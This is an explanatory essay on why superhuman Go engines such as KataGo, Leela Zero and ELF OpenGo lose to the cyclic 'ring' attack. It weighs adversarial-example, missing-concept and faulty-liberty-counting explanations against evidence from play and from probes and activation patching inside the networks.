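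In one respect, robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in image classification. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* points out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well and being robust. A perfect player would play well against every opponent, including one trained to exploit it. An image classifier's fragile features help it on ordinary pictures, so removing them can make it less accurate. Go engines remain vulnerable even without this trade-off, which could mean that robustness is hard everywhere or that the engines have a flaw specific to Go.

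### The same kind of search found the Go weakness

The adversary that beats KataGo was found by much the same kind of search that produces adversarial images. Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed, queried its outputs and used an optimiser to search for any play that made it lose. They didn't direct the search towards rings of stones, and the first weakness it found was an unrelated one, that KataGo sometimes passed too early. An adversary trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo used this to win 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers found the cyclic attack only after they had fixed that weakness and trained another adversary.

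Playing strangely is not enough to beat the patched KataGo. The team also tried four scripted strategies, including playing random moves and mirroring the opponent's moves. None did well even when the patched KataGo played without search, although the mirror strategy won very occasionally. This counts against the idea that KataGo fails whenever a position is unlike its training games, because random moves produce many such positions. As with image classifiers, unusual inputs do little harm unless someone has selected them to cause errors.

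Other game-playing networks have lost in similar ways. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave and colleagues (2020) trained opponents that beat simulated robots without playing the game well. One goalkeeper won by falling over and lying in odd positions, which made the kicker miss. Timbers and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind attacked a private copy of AlphaZero at Go. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits.

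If nearly every network loses to a trained adversary, one more loss is weak evidence about what a particular network has learned. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let C be the claim that an engine has connected concepts of group, liberty and capture, and let F be the finding that a trained adversary can beat it:

odds of C after F = odds of C before F × P(F given C) / P(F given not C)

Suppose a trained adversary would beat 90% of engines that have the concepts and 100% of engines that lack them. Then learning that one beats KataGo lowers the odds that KataGo has the concepts by only a tenth. This is the best argument for the adversarial-example reading, and it explains why people who know the research on adversarial images are often unimpressed by KataGo's losses alone.

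The actual finding is more specific than F, however. The engines lose because they leave a large, capturable group undefended, and the group is a ring. An engine that cannot apply the idea of liberties to rings has exactly this weakness, while an engine with sound concepts might have lost through any of its other weaknesses, such as passing too soon. The specific finding therefore lowers the odds of C by more than F does. How much more depends on how many other weaknesses the optimiser could have found first, which nobody knows.

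### Transfer to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Adversarial images made for one network often fool other, separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues tested whether their adversary does the same by playing it, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo, another open-source engine, had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move, and ELF OpenGo had 80,000 simulated lines of play. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

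These rates are low, and imprecise because there were so few games. The true figures could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo. But even the best human players almost never beat engines at these settings, and a player with the adversary's beginner rank would expect to lose all 274 games. The 13 wins are therefore hard to explain unless both engines have a flaw that the adversary can exploit.

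The adversary was also at a disadvantage against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo because its search uses KataGo's network to predict the victim's replies, so these engines kept making moves it had not predicted. A person can adapt when that happens. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand even at 100,000 visits, and other players have since used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary's low win rate therefore mostly reflects how closely its training had fitted it to KataGo, and is weak evidence of how serious the weakness is in the other engines.

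Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use transfer to distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. Some exploit fragile features that any network trained on similar data tends to learn, so they usually fool other networks too. Others, which the researchers call adversarial bugs, exploit irregularities in one network's weights. To tell them apart, the researchers train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and check whether the example also changes the copies' outputs. In one test, they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the pictures. About 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures still produced the attacker's chosen wrong label, while about 86% of those designed not to transfer went back to the correct label.

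By this standard, the cyclic attack looks much more like a fragile feature than a bug in one set of weights. It works on engines with different weights and different inputs, and people can carry it out with many arrangements of stones. An obvious candidate for the feature is the shortcut mentioned in the previous section, that a big group around a few dead-looking stones is safe. Let f be +1 for groups of this kind. In self-play, f is a useful guide to whether a group is safe. But an opponent can use legal moves to create positions in which f is +1 and the group is lost, so f isn't robust. Engines that learn from their own games would all tend to pick up this shortcut, because strong play produces similar positions whichever engine is playing.

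This version of the adversarial-example reading fits the transfer results best, and it now also makes a claim about what the engine has learned about Go. An engine that relies on f has learned to judge groups by what they surround instead of by how many liberties they have, at least in the positions at issue. Someone who favours the missing-concept reading could accept nearly all of that.

Transfer between stages of KataGo's training was less consistent. An adversary that beat the final network also did well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that different snapshots have different weaknesses. Perhaps KataGo acquired the fragile feature only as it became stronger. The early snapshot may also have been too weak to surround the inner group, so there was no ring to capture.

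### How alike are the two kinds of failure?

The ring is better compared with adversarial pictures that need not be close to any original, which researchers have also studied, than with the panda. The usual adversarial picture, like the panda, looks unchanged to a person, but every stone in a lost Go game is in plain view, and a competent player can see what is about to happen. These differences make some people reluctant to call both the panda and the ring adversarial examples.

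Hendrycks and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard classifier got wrong. Another classifier, which they had not used to choose the photographs, got only about 2% right. They attributed much of the failure to the classifiers' reliance on colour, texture and background. Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which an attacker may submit any picture that human judges agree clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. The defender's classifier must never confidently mistake one for the other.

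| | Small changes to pictures | Natural and unrestricted pictures | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | At most ε per pixel | No limit | No limit, built up over dozens of moves |
| Visibility | Usually none | Everything is visible | Every stone is visible |
| Legality of the input | Valid as a file, but no camera would produce it | Real photographs, or any clear picture | Reached by legal moves only |
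| Can people describe it? | Rarely | Sometimes ("odd background") | Yes, in a few sentences |
| Can people repeat it by hand? | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Natural occurrence | Practically never | Yes, for the photographs | Fewer than one game in a thousand, by Wu's estimate |

The size and visibility of the change matter little. Researchers use the limit ε for convenience, because it guarantees that the correct label hasn't changed and they don't have to ask a person about every picture. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that Go has no obvious equivalent. Go doesn't need one, since the rules determine which groups a player can capture. The paper instead calls an engine "human robust" if nobody can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. This resembles the bird-or-bicycle contest, where the attacker may also do anything permitted and human judgement sets the standard.

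It matters more that people can describe and repeat the cyclic attack. Nobody could study the difference between the panda image and the one classified as a "gibbon" and then alter a new photograph by hand to the same effect. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying game records and then used it in new games. A weakness people can learn this way must follow a regularity they can recognise, which here concerns groups of stones and what surrounds them. Natural adversarial photographs also follow such regularities to some extent, and the usual diagnosis for them too is that the classifier relies on the wrong features.

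Rarity doesn't separate the two cases either. Large ring-shaped groups whose survival is in doubt are uncommon, but they do occur in ordinary games, just as difficult photographs occasionally turn up. The adversary can produce one in nearly every game, but only because the victim places the stones of the ring itself. An adversarial picture requires no such cooperation. KataGo must first help build the ring and then fail to defend it, and it makes these mistakes over a hundred moves or more, running a new search for each one.

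### A failure can be adversarial and conceptual

On the adversarial-example reading, the Go losses are the same kind of error that image classifiers make, and good evidence supports this. The reading also claims that the losses therefore reveal nothing in particular about the engines' Go concepts. That would follow only if the other systems that make such errors weren't missing concepts themselves.

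Image classifiers often lack the ordinary human concepts of the objects they label. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and classifiers on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard classifier. A classifier that relies mostly on texture does not have the ordinary human concept of a cat, whether or not anyone attacks it.

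A classifier defended against small changes also does not reliably learn the human concept. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two defended classifiers would label differently, such as a lion for one and a race car for the other. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because the two classifiers gave opposite answers and exactly one could match each person's choice. A fairer test used 17 other defended classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

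The philosopher Cameron Buckner urges caution about calling such disagreements errors. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020), he argues that some fragile features may be real patterns that people can't perceive. Others may be artefacts of how networks process their inputs, but even these might be useful to anyone who understands them. The correct label for a picture depends partly on human interests, so a classifier could be detecting a real pattern other than the one people asked for. This defence doesn't apply to Go, because the rules remove a ring without liberties from the board. An engine that put its chance of winning at 99% and then lost the ring was wrong.

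Vulnerability doesn't show that a concept is absent either, because people are slightly vulnerable too. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The changes came from attacks on neural networks, and neither version looked like a cat. Participants still chose the version pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 levels and viewing time was unlimited.

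These people have the concept of a cat. The changes slightly biased their answers in a forced choice, whereas similar changes can make a classifier confidently wrong, and KataGo's misjudgements of rings look far more like the classifier's errors. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because KataGo's adversary played about a million games against a frozen victim, while nobody has optimised a picture against a particular person's brain, frozen and open to unlimited queries. People might do much worse under the same treatment.

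The adversarial-example and missing-concept readings can both be true, because "adversarial" describes how someone found the failure and a missing concept is a flaw the network already had. An optimiser searches for anything that makes the victim lose, so it can find such a flaw. The readings conflict only if one adds that the engine's concepts are sound and the attack merely disrupts them, as superposition would allow. Supporting that claim would require finding, inside the network, an accurate count of the ring's liberties and showing how the position keeps that count from affecting the engine's moves.

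General vulnerability also doesn't explain why the engines fail in such similar ways. Adversaries that researchers later trained against engines with various defences mostly used rings again, and switching from convolutional networks to a transformer did not remove the weakness. If the engines' blind spots were scattered at random among the possible positions, separate searches should have found different ones. Wu also found that breaking the ring often corrects the misjudgement, which general vulnerability doesn't explain.

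## The case for a liberty count that fails only on loops

The faulty-counting explanation comes from David Wu, KataGo's creator, who posts on LessWrong as "polytope". In his account, the engines' method of counting liberties works for groups that branch like a tree but gives far too high a number for a group that closes into a large loop. An engine would then overestimate the liberties of a ring that is about to die, and play elsewhere.

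### Passing subtotals from stone to stone

In a convolutional network, information about one end of a group takes many layers to reach the other end. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. The network also has to learn each step separately, because its layers don't share weights.

A natural way to count liberties under these conditions is to pass subtotals along the group. Suppose a stone has an empty point to its north, and earlier layers have brought it a subtotal of 3 from the stones to the east and 1 from the stones to the west. The next layer adds the northern liberty to each subtotal, then passes 4 to the west and 2 to the east. The total at the stone is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

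In symbols, let l(i) be the number of empty points next to stone i, and m(i→j) the subtotal that goes from stone i to its neighbour j:

m(i→j) = l(i) + Σ m(k→i), summed over the neighbours k of i other than j

total(i) = l(i) + Σ m(k→i), summed over all neighbours k of i

Leaving j out of the first sum stops a subtotal from going straight back to where it came from.

A toy example shows how this goes wrong, though its numbers don't come from a real network. It has 12 stones, each with one liberty that no other stone touches, so the true count is 12. All subtotals start at zero, and each round represents one layer.

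| Round | Straight row, end stone | Straight row, sixth stone | Closed ring, any stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| 11 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 | 41 |

In the row, every total climbs to 12 and stays there, because the subtotals run out of stones at the ends. A ring has no ends, so both subtotals that reach a stone grow by one in every round, and the total after t rounds is 2t + 1. At round 5, only the stone directly opposite is missing. At round 6, both subtotals include it and the total passes the true count. Each later round adds liberties that the total already includes. If an enemy stone replaces one stone of the ring, the remaining 11 form a C, and their total never exceeds 11.

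(On a real board, a ring this small would also have at least one empty point inside it, shared by two or more of its stones. The toy leaves that out.)

The rings that engines lose are larger and have fewer liberties. Consider a ring of 30 stones with six private liberties, one on every fifth stone. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, so 40 rounds is a conservative assumption. After 40 rounds, each subtotal has gone around the ring one and a third times and picked up eight liberties, which makes the total 16 or 17. This ring would easily lose a capturing race against a group with ten liberties, but a network that relied on the sum would predict an easy win for the ring.

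An error of this size would also explain why *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* advises attackers to start filling liberties even when the race looks hopeless.

### A set of points or a running sum

In a later comment on that post, Wu describes two "abstractions" that a network could learn. One is the number of distinct empty points next to the group, which is the definition in the rules. The other is the running sum, with a penalty wherever the group touches the same empty point from several sides. The penalty corrects for local overlaps, such as the point in the crook of an L-shaped group, but not for a subtotal that comes back around a ring, because no single point on the board looks unusual when that happens.

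The set is mathematically more elegant, but the sum is easier to compute because the network doesn't have to record which points and stones it has already counted. Wu notes that programmers also make the mistake of leaving out such a record. A routine that follows links between items is shorter if it doesn't check where it has already been, and it works until the links form a cycle. Belief propagation, a statistical method for combining evidence by passing messages between linked variables, has the same problem. It is exact when the links form a tree, but on a loop it can count the same evidence several times.

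But ordinary Go groups contain loops too, so they aren't really trees. Four stones in a square block form a loop, and so do the stones around a one-point eye. Wu expects no trouble from loops as small as the ring around an eye, because a few layers are enough to take in the whole shape, such shapes are extremely common in the training data, and the network has to recognise them anyway to tell whether a group has two eyes. This is plausible, but it means that the network can't be using the bare formula. It would need the running sum plus learned corrections for small loops, and those corrections would have to stop working at some size between the ring around an eye and the ring around an enemy group.

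### Why training would leave the error in place

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. This excludes rings that are safe for some other reason, such as having two eyes, because an inflated count does no harm there. If the estimate also holds for self-play, the 4.2 million games of KataGo's first main run included at most about 4,200 in which the set and the sum gave different answers about whether a large group was safe.

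A network could avoid double counting if each subtotal also recorded where its liberties came from, or which parts of the loop it had already passed through. This would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn. Training improves the network in small steps, each of which has to reduce the average error on the training games. The running sum already gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of those games, so training does little to push the network from the simple method to the correct one.

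Self-play may make the error worse. Both players use the same network, so if it overrates a ring's safety, the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives, and the result of the game reinforces the inflated liberty count.

Wu found support for his estimate after KataGo's training began to start some games from positions with rings already on the board. He put the share of these games at a few tenths of a percent. Within two months the network's forecasts for many ring positions had changed dramatically, so he concluded that such positions must have been much rarer than that before. Wang and colleagues give the share as only 0.08%, which is below Wu's upper limit for rings that arise naturally. His inference still holds if natural rings are much rarer than one game in a thousand. The network may also learn more about rings from a game that starts in the middle of an attack than from one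 in which a ring happens to form.

### Breaking the ring

Wu pointed to three positions, A, B and C, to answer the objection that KataGo copes with inner liberties in simpler problems. All three contain a surrounded group. KataGo misjudges A, where the surrounding stones form a closed ring, but correctly judges B and C, where they do not.

Wu compared closed rings with rings broken by a crosscut, a square of four points in which Black holds one diagonal and White the other. A gap in the ring could let the inner group escape, which would change the position completely, but a crosscut breaks the line of surrounding stones without giving the stones inside a way out. Wu also varied where the liberties were. The engine went wrong on the closed rings but not on the broken ones, whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or were shared with the inner group. This suggests that inner liberties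 do not cause the error.

The edited positions also count against the idea that the engines rely on a shortcut such as "a big group around a few dead-looking stones is safe". In B and C, a big group still surrounds dead-looking stones, so an engine using this shortcut should get those positions wrong too. The running sum predicts the observed pattern because it is too high only when subtotals can travel all the way around a loop.

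This is the best behavioural evidence for the hypothesis, but it is informal. Wu writes that the pattern held "across many positions" without giving a number or publishing the engine's forecasts for each. Besides opening a loop, a crosscut creates a point of contact where players usually have to fight, and that alone might improve the network's evaluation of the surrounding group. Wang and colleagues saw a related difference inside the network, where a few channels in one layer responded differently when a single stone broke the ring.

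Wu also tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of the AlphaZero method. All three misjudged the positions badly, as KataGo does. This fits an explanation based on convolution and scarce data, which the engines share, but not one based on an accident of KataGo's training.

### How sure Wu is, and what remains unexplained

Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution together with the scarcity of rings is the main reason for the failure, though he allowed that the details of the message passing might be wrong or that something subtler might also be at work. For the more specific claim that the networks learned the running sum and not the set, he gave no percentage and wrote that he was hypothesising "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

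KataGo receives the liberty counts of groups with three liberties or fewer as input, so it doesn't need a running sum for them. This is a difficulty for the specific claim, which can explain why KataGo ignores a ring with six liberties, but not so easily why it often remains confident when the ring has two.

Miscounted eyes may fill this gap. Wu has suggested that the networks overcount eyes as they overcount liberties, by passing a partial eye around the ring until it registers as two or more. That would be a more serious mistake, because the importance of a liberty count depends on the neighbouring groups, while a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it. This rule holds almost without exception in training, so a network that detected two eyes in a ring could be expected to disregard the liberty marks. Wu says his experiments with the engines suggest this too, but the explanation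 also weakens the claim that the fault lies in counting liberties.

Strong players care about how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, and a strong engine may count this instead of literal liberties. For example, a group with two liberties takes three moves to capture if one liberty is an eye and the opponent can fill the other only after a preparatory move. Wu expects the networks to track something like this number, which is fuzzier than the count in the toy case and may depend on which enemy group is in the race.

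The liberty count may also fail on groups that don't form loops. Users of Leela Zero had collected positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was in atari, and Wu himself took these as a sign that networks build up layers of heuristics instead of learning a general method. If some of those groups didn't form loops, then Leela Zero's count was unreliable for large groups in general, and loops are just the easiest case to exploit.

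Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer, which can combine distant points in a single layer, would do any better. Researchers later found that one was still vulnerable, which makes it harder to attribute the vulnerability to convolution alone.

### Connectedness and insideness

The suspicion that networks built from local detectors have trouble with connected shapes is decades older than superhuman Go engines. In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and Papert (1967) studied the perceptron, an early neural network that takes a weighted sum of the outputs of many simple detectors and returns yes if the sum reaches a threshold. They proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece if each detector covers only a small region.

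The proof takes four pictures. Imagine a figure with a switch at each end, too far apart for any detector to see both, which is in one piece when exactly one switch is flipped. Let f₀₀ be the sum with neither switch flipped, f₁₀ and f₀₁ the sums with one flipped, and f₁₁ the sum with both flipped. Flipping the second switch changes the sum by the same amount whatever the position of the first, so

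f₁₁ = f₁₀ + f₀₁ − f₀₀

The perceptron has to accept the two connected figures, so f₁₀ and f₀₁ are at least θ. It has to reject the figure with neither switch flipped, so f₀₀ is below θ. But then f₁₁ is above θ, and the perceptron accepts a figure that is in two pieces.

Minsky and Papert also showed that detectors can't determine whether a figure is connected if each takes input from only a fixed number of points, even when those points are widely scattered. The number required grows without limit as the picture gets larger. They expected the same to hold for determining whether a figure contains a hole, which is close to determining whether a group forms a ring. They traced the difficulty to the "inherently serial character" of connectedness. A procedure that follows the edges of the figure step by step can determine whether the figure is connected while keeping track of only two positions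 at a time.

None of this proves that KataGo can't count the liberties of a ring. The computer scientist DeLiang Wang points out in *On Connectedness* (2000) that the theorem is about perceptrons with a single layer of detectors, and he knew of no general result for networks with more layers. Even a single-layer perceptron can solve the problem for pictures of one fixed size, if it has an impractically large number of detectors. A Go board has a fixed size, and KataGo's dozens of layers work one after another, so it can do some of the step-by-step computation that the perceptron can't.

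Training may not find every solution that a network can represent, though, and a more recent study examines the two questions separately. In *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021) gave networks pictures of a single closed curve and asked which pixels lay inside it. They first proved that networks of practical size can solve this for every possible curve. One solution colours the outside region, starting at the border of the picture and spreading one pixel per step until it reaches the curve. The pixels left uncoloured are inside.

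Then they trained networks on 95,000 pictures from each of several families of curves. The best networks were almost perfect on new curves from the family they had trained on, but failed on other families, and a more varied training set did not reliably help. One network had learned patterns specific to its training curves rather than a general way to tell inside from outside. Some of its units responded to close parallel lines and others to the space in the middle of a spiral.

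Villalobos and colleagues got a general solution by training recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, on pictures about 14 to 18 pixels across. On pictures 42 pixels across, these networks got every pixel right in at least 80% of cases for every family of curves. The same kind of network trained on full-size pictures did so in less than 40% of cases for two of the three families. The successful networks had learned to colour in the outside region. The researchers left open whether any change to training would lead to the general solution in networks that apply each layer only once, as KataGo does.

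The parallel with Go is close but not exact. Insideness is a different task, and those networks failed on whole families of curves, while the engines handle nearly every shape of group. But the study shows that training may not find the right method, even when the network can represent it and training accuracy is nearly perfect. Wu's hypothesis depends on the same being true of counting liberties.

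### What it shares with the other two readings

The faulty-counting reading agrees with the missing-concept reading that the engines' concept of a liberty differs from the one in the rules. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes it as "arbitrarily close to, and yet distinct from" the real concept, and regards that as a serious failure in a game with such simple rules. But an engine with a running sum applies its concept to rings too, using one general method rather than a separate detector for each shape, and its count for a ring falls as the opponent fills the liberties. The count has no fixed scale, however, since 16 means sixteen liberties for a wall of stones but only six for the ring of 30. Whether that is a missing concept or a slightly wrong one depends on how strict a definition one adopts.

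This account explains why the error survived training, and why someone had to search for it, in the same way the adversarial-example reading does. The running sum, like the shortcut about big groups, would be a useful feature that isn't robust, and separately trained engines would all tend to learn it.

Unlike the other two explanations, Wu's hypothesis also predicts the size of the error. The network's liberty count should jump when a stone closes a ring, then fall by more than one each time the opponent fills a liberty. In the ring of 30 stones, the count should fall by between two and three each time.

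## Evidence from inside the networks

Games alone can't test Wu's prediction, which is about a number inside the network, because an engine that miscounts a ring's liberties may play the same moves as one that counts them correctly but doesn't use the count. But anyone who runs an open-source engine can record its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In KataGo and Leela Zero, each layer's activations are divided into channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board. The networks that researchers have examined have about 40 layers of 256 channels, or roughly 3.7 million unlabelled numbers for a single position.

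### Reading concepts out of a Go network

The usual tool is a probe, a simple model that learns to read one property of the position from the activations of one layer. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe calculates

P(property present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only the probe's weights, w and b, while the network stays frozen. If the probe then does well on new positions, the layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

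In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) trained linear probes on two Go networks. One was ELF OpenGo, an engine that people have since beaten with the cyclic attack. The other had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The researchers took positions from 9,524 games in which volunteers had commented on the moves, and labelled each position in two ways. Handwritten rules checked the board for four patterns (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls), and a word search recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the comment.

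The scores below are AUC values, which measure the chance that a probe ranks a random position with the property above a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe had to predict | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns on the board, average of four | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Words in the comment, average of 30 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
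| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Connected" | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The low score for the word "atari" must come from the comments, not from any trouble the networks have with atari. The probe for the word reached only 0.69, even though the imitation network's input already sorts stones by their number of liberties. Annotators often don't mention an atari that everyone can see, and they sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game.

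We can also learn little about rings from the high scores. None of the four patterns is a group, a liberty count or a capture. A wall is four or more stones in a row. An eye is an empty area that stones of one colour completely surround, so the inside of a ring around an enemy group never counts as one. Ladders, which depend most on liberties, had by far the lowest scores of the four.

ELF OpenGo's layers carry accurate information about such patterns in ordinary games, but the engine still misjudges rings. A liberty probe built only on ordinary games would not settle the main question even if it succeeded, because the correct count and Wu's running sum agree on nearly every group in those games. A probe for atari would be almost pointless for KataGo, because the input Wu describes already marks atari.

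*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) splits the output of a value network into contributions from small combinations of stones. Professional players recognised some of these, such as the low value of a stone that added nothing to the shape beside it, but others confused them. For example, one combination of three stones favoured White with a score of 1.00, while another that shared two of those stones favoured Black with a score of −1.15. An engine that relied on many narrow patterns might well produce such results, but so might an engine with sound concepts if the method splits a single judgement into pieces that mean little on their own.

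### Information that a network has but may not use

A probe can find a correlation between a network's activations and a concept even if the network never uses that information. The activations also still contain the raw position, so the probe may compute part of the concept itself.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, addressed both problems by studying an agent trained with the AlphaZero method to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. For each concept, they trained one probe on normal boards and another on boards whose cells they had shuffled in a fixed way. Shuffled boards hold the same information but no meaningful shapes, so the researchers credited the network only with the difference between the two probes' scores. They also built 100 test boards per concept. For the useful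 patterns, the agent would win if it played the moves the concept called for and lose if it didn't.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the useful patterns to win. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still played in them in 25% of the tests. This isn't clear evidence of unused knowledge, because the probes also scored lower on these cells, and a wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided. Lovering and colleagues also didn't alter the activations to see whether the agent's play changed. KataGo's losses are a clearer example of unused knowledge, because its predicted chance of winning often stays high even when the ring's liberties are marked correctly.

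The Hex agent began to pass the tests before the probes found much improvement inside the network. This suggests that search discovered the concepts first and training then copied them into the network. If KataGo learns the same way, its network could learn to judge rings only from games in which search had found the capture, and self-play would have produced very few such games.

A network can also fail in the opposite way, by using a concept but having it wrong. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, looked for this in LoGos, a language model that recommends and explains Go moves but is not a superhuman engine. They used 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of positions that differ in only one feature. In each pair, a move put a group in atari on the first board but not on the second, where the researchers had relocated a single stone to give the group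 an extra liberty.

After further training on Go terms, LoGos recognised 72.7% of real ataris, but it also labelled 59.6% of the boards without an atari as having one. It classified both boards correctly in only 14.6% of pairs. Its accuracy on real ataris fell from 69.8% for groups of two stones to 58.0% for groups of five or more. The false labels were also associated with bad move choices. On boards where the model labelled a false atari, it clearly preferred one of two candidate moves only 10.9% of the time, but when it did, it chose the useless "atari" 90.8% of the time. When it correctly labelled a board as having no atari and had a clear preference, it chose the useless move 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the label caused the choice.

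LoGos is too different from KataGo for its mistakes to be strong evidence about KataGo's. The experiment is more useful as a warning about method. LoGos would have seemed fairly competent on a test made up only of real ataris. The one-stone change showed how little its answers depended on the decisive liberty.

### How Leela Zero reads ladders

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. Haoxing Du did this for ladders in Leela Zero in 2023, while at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. She chose Leela Zero because KataGo's inputs already include which ladders work.

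A ladder fails if the fleeing side already has a stone in its path, which Go players call a ladder breaker. The breaker may be far away, but it determines whether the attacker should continue. Du made 50 pairs of boards, with and without a breaker, and measured the probability the policy output gave to continuing the ladder. The geometric mean was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network's output clearly depends on the breaker.

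To find out where, Du used activation patching, a causal intervention. She ran the network on the board without a breaker but overwrote some of its activations with those from the board that had one. If p is the probability of the ladder move, then

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))

An effect of 0% means the patch made no difference, and 100% means the policy output for the move is the same as it would be with the breaker on the board.

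Most of the judgement depends on a single channel, number 118. Patching it in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower a probability of 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%, which would lower it only to about 27%. The judgement forms about as early as it can, given that information in Leela Zero travels at most two points per layer.

Channel 118 seems to indicate a possible ladder breaker, but it does not detect ladders themselves. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy output changed completely but the channel hardly changed. Other parts of the network must determine whether there is a ladder to break. A visualisation of the channel beside the board could easily have led someone to conclude that it detects ladders. Du's account of how the signal forms is incomplete. The 154 combinations of layer and channel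 that she identified as contributing to it together reproduced only 31.5% of the difference between the boards.

The study gives some support to the view that engines learn many narrow patterns. Channel 118 detects ladders that run in one diagonal direction, and the other three directions seem to have similar channels. A person who understands a ladder in one direction understands it in all four. But a convolutional network has no built-in way to reuse what it learned in one direction for another, and four detectors are enough to cover every direction. Separate detectors would work much less well for groups, which can take any shape.

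Leela Zero also judged ladders much less accurately when they were unusually short or long at the start. Du attributed this to the training games, where players almost never play ladders out. So the engine can misjudge rare positions even without a ring or an attacker, which fits a general lack of robust concepts somewhat better than an error specific to rings.

### A few channels respond to the closed ring

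Wang and colleagues looked inside the KataGo network that their adversary had beaten, using four minimal pairs and no search.

| Position | Difference between the two boards | Response in layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, ring lost | Two neighbouring stones change colour, which closes or breaks the ring | Clear |
| From a human's game against KataGo, ring lost | One stone changes colour, which closes or breaks the ring | Clear |
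| Adapted from a game by the adversary, ring safe | One stone moves by a point, which closes the ring or leaves a gap | Visible but fainter |
| Same game, ring already broken | One stone moves, which makes no difference to the ring | None |

In the first two pairs, the change leaves all liberty counts, the safety of every group and the best next moves the same, and it changes the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluate the two boards in each pair very differently. The liberty marks in the input can't explain this, because the true counts are equal.

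The activations for the two boards were fairly similar up to layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly, especially two that the researchers label M4 and K15. They differed across the whole board, not just around the altered stones.

The researchers also compared the version of the network that the adversary had beaten with four earlier and four later versions, using one of the closed-ring positions. The last two versions, which had trained on ring positions, differed from the beaten version far more than the others did. The newest differed little up to about layer 11 but strongly from about layer 21 onwards. In layer 26, its differences were concentrated in the same channels that had responded when the researchers broke the ring, so further training had much the same effect on those channels as breaking the ring.

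### Why the difference doesn't identify an algorithm

These comparisons show where the network's responses to the two boards differ most visibly, but not which calculation caused the difference. The response at M4 and K15 might encode an inflated liberty count, the presence of a ring, or simply that the player to move is winning.

The last possibility accounts for everything in the table. KataGo's forecast differs greatly between the boards in the first two pairs, so a channel that tracks who is winning would differ too, regardless of what caused the error. It would differ across the whole board because who is winning isn't tied to a particular location. When the ring is safe anyway, the forecast should change less, and the response should be fainter. Further training improved the forecasts, so it would have changed this channel as well. Wang and colleagues also found that the sign of the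 activations depends on whose turn it is, which would be expected if the channels tracked which player is ahead.

The fourth pair doesn't rule out this explanation, since moving that stone doesn't change the ring or, presumably, the forecast. A better control would change the forecast just as much without involving a ring. The researchers caution that layer 26 may be only where the problem shows most strongly, not where it starts. KataGo's global pooling could spread a local mistake from an earlier layer to every point at once.

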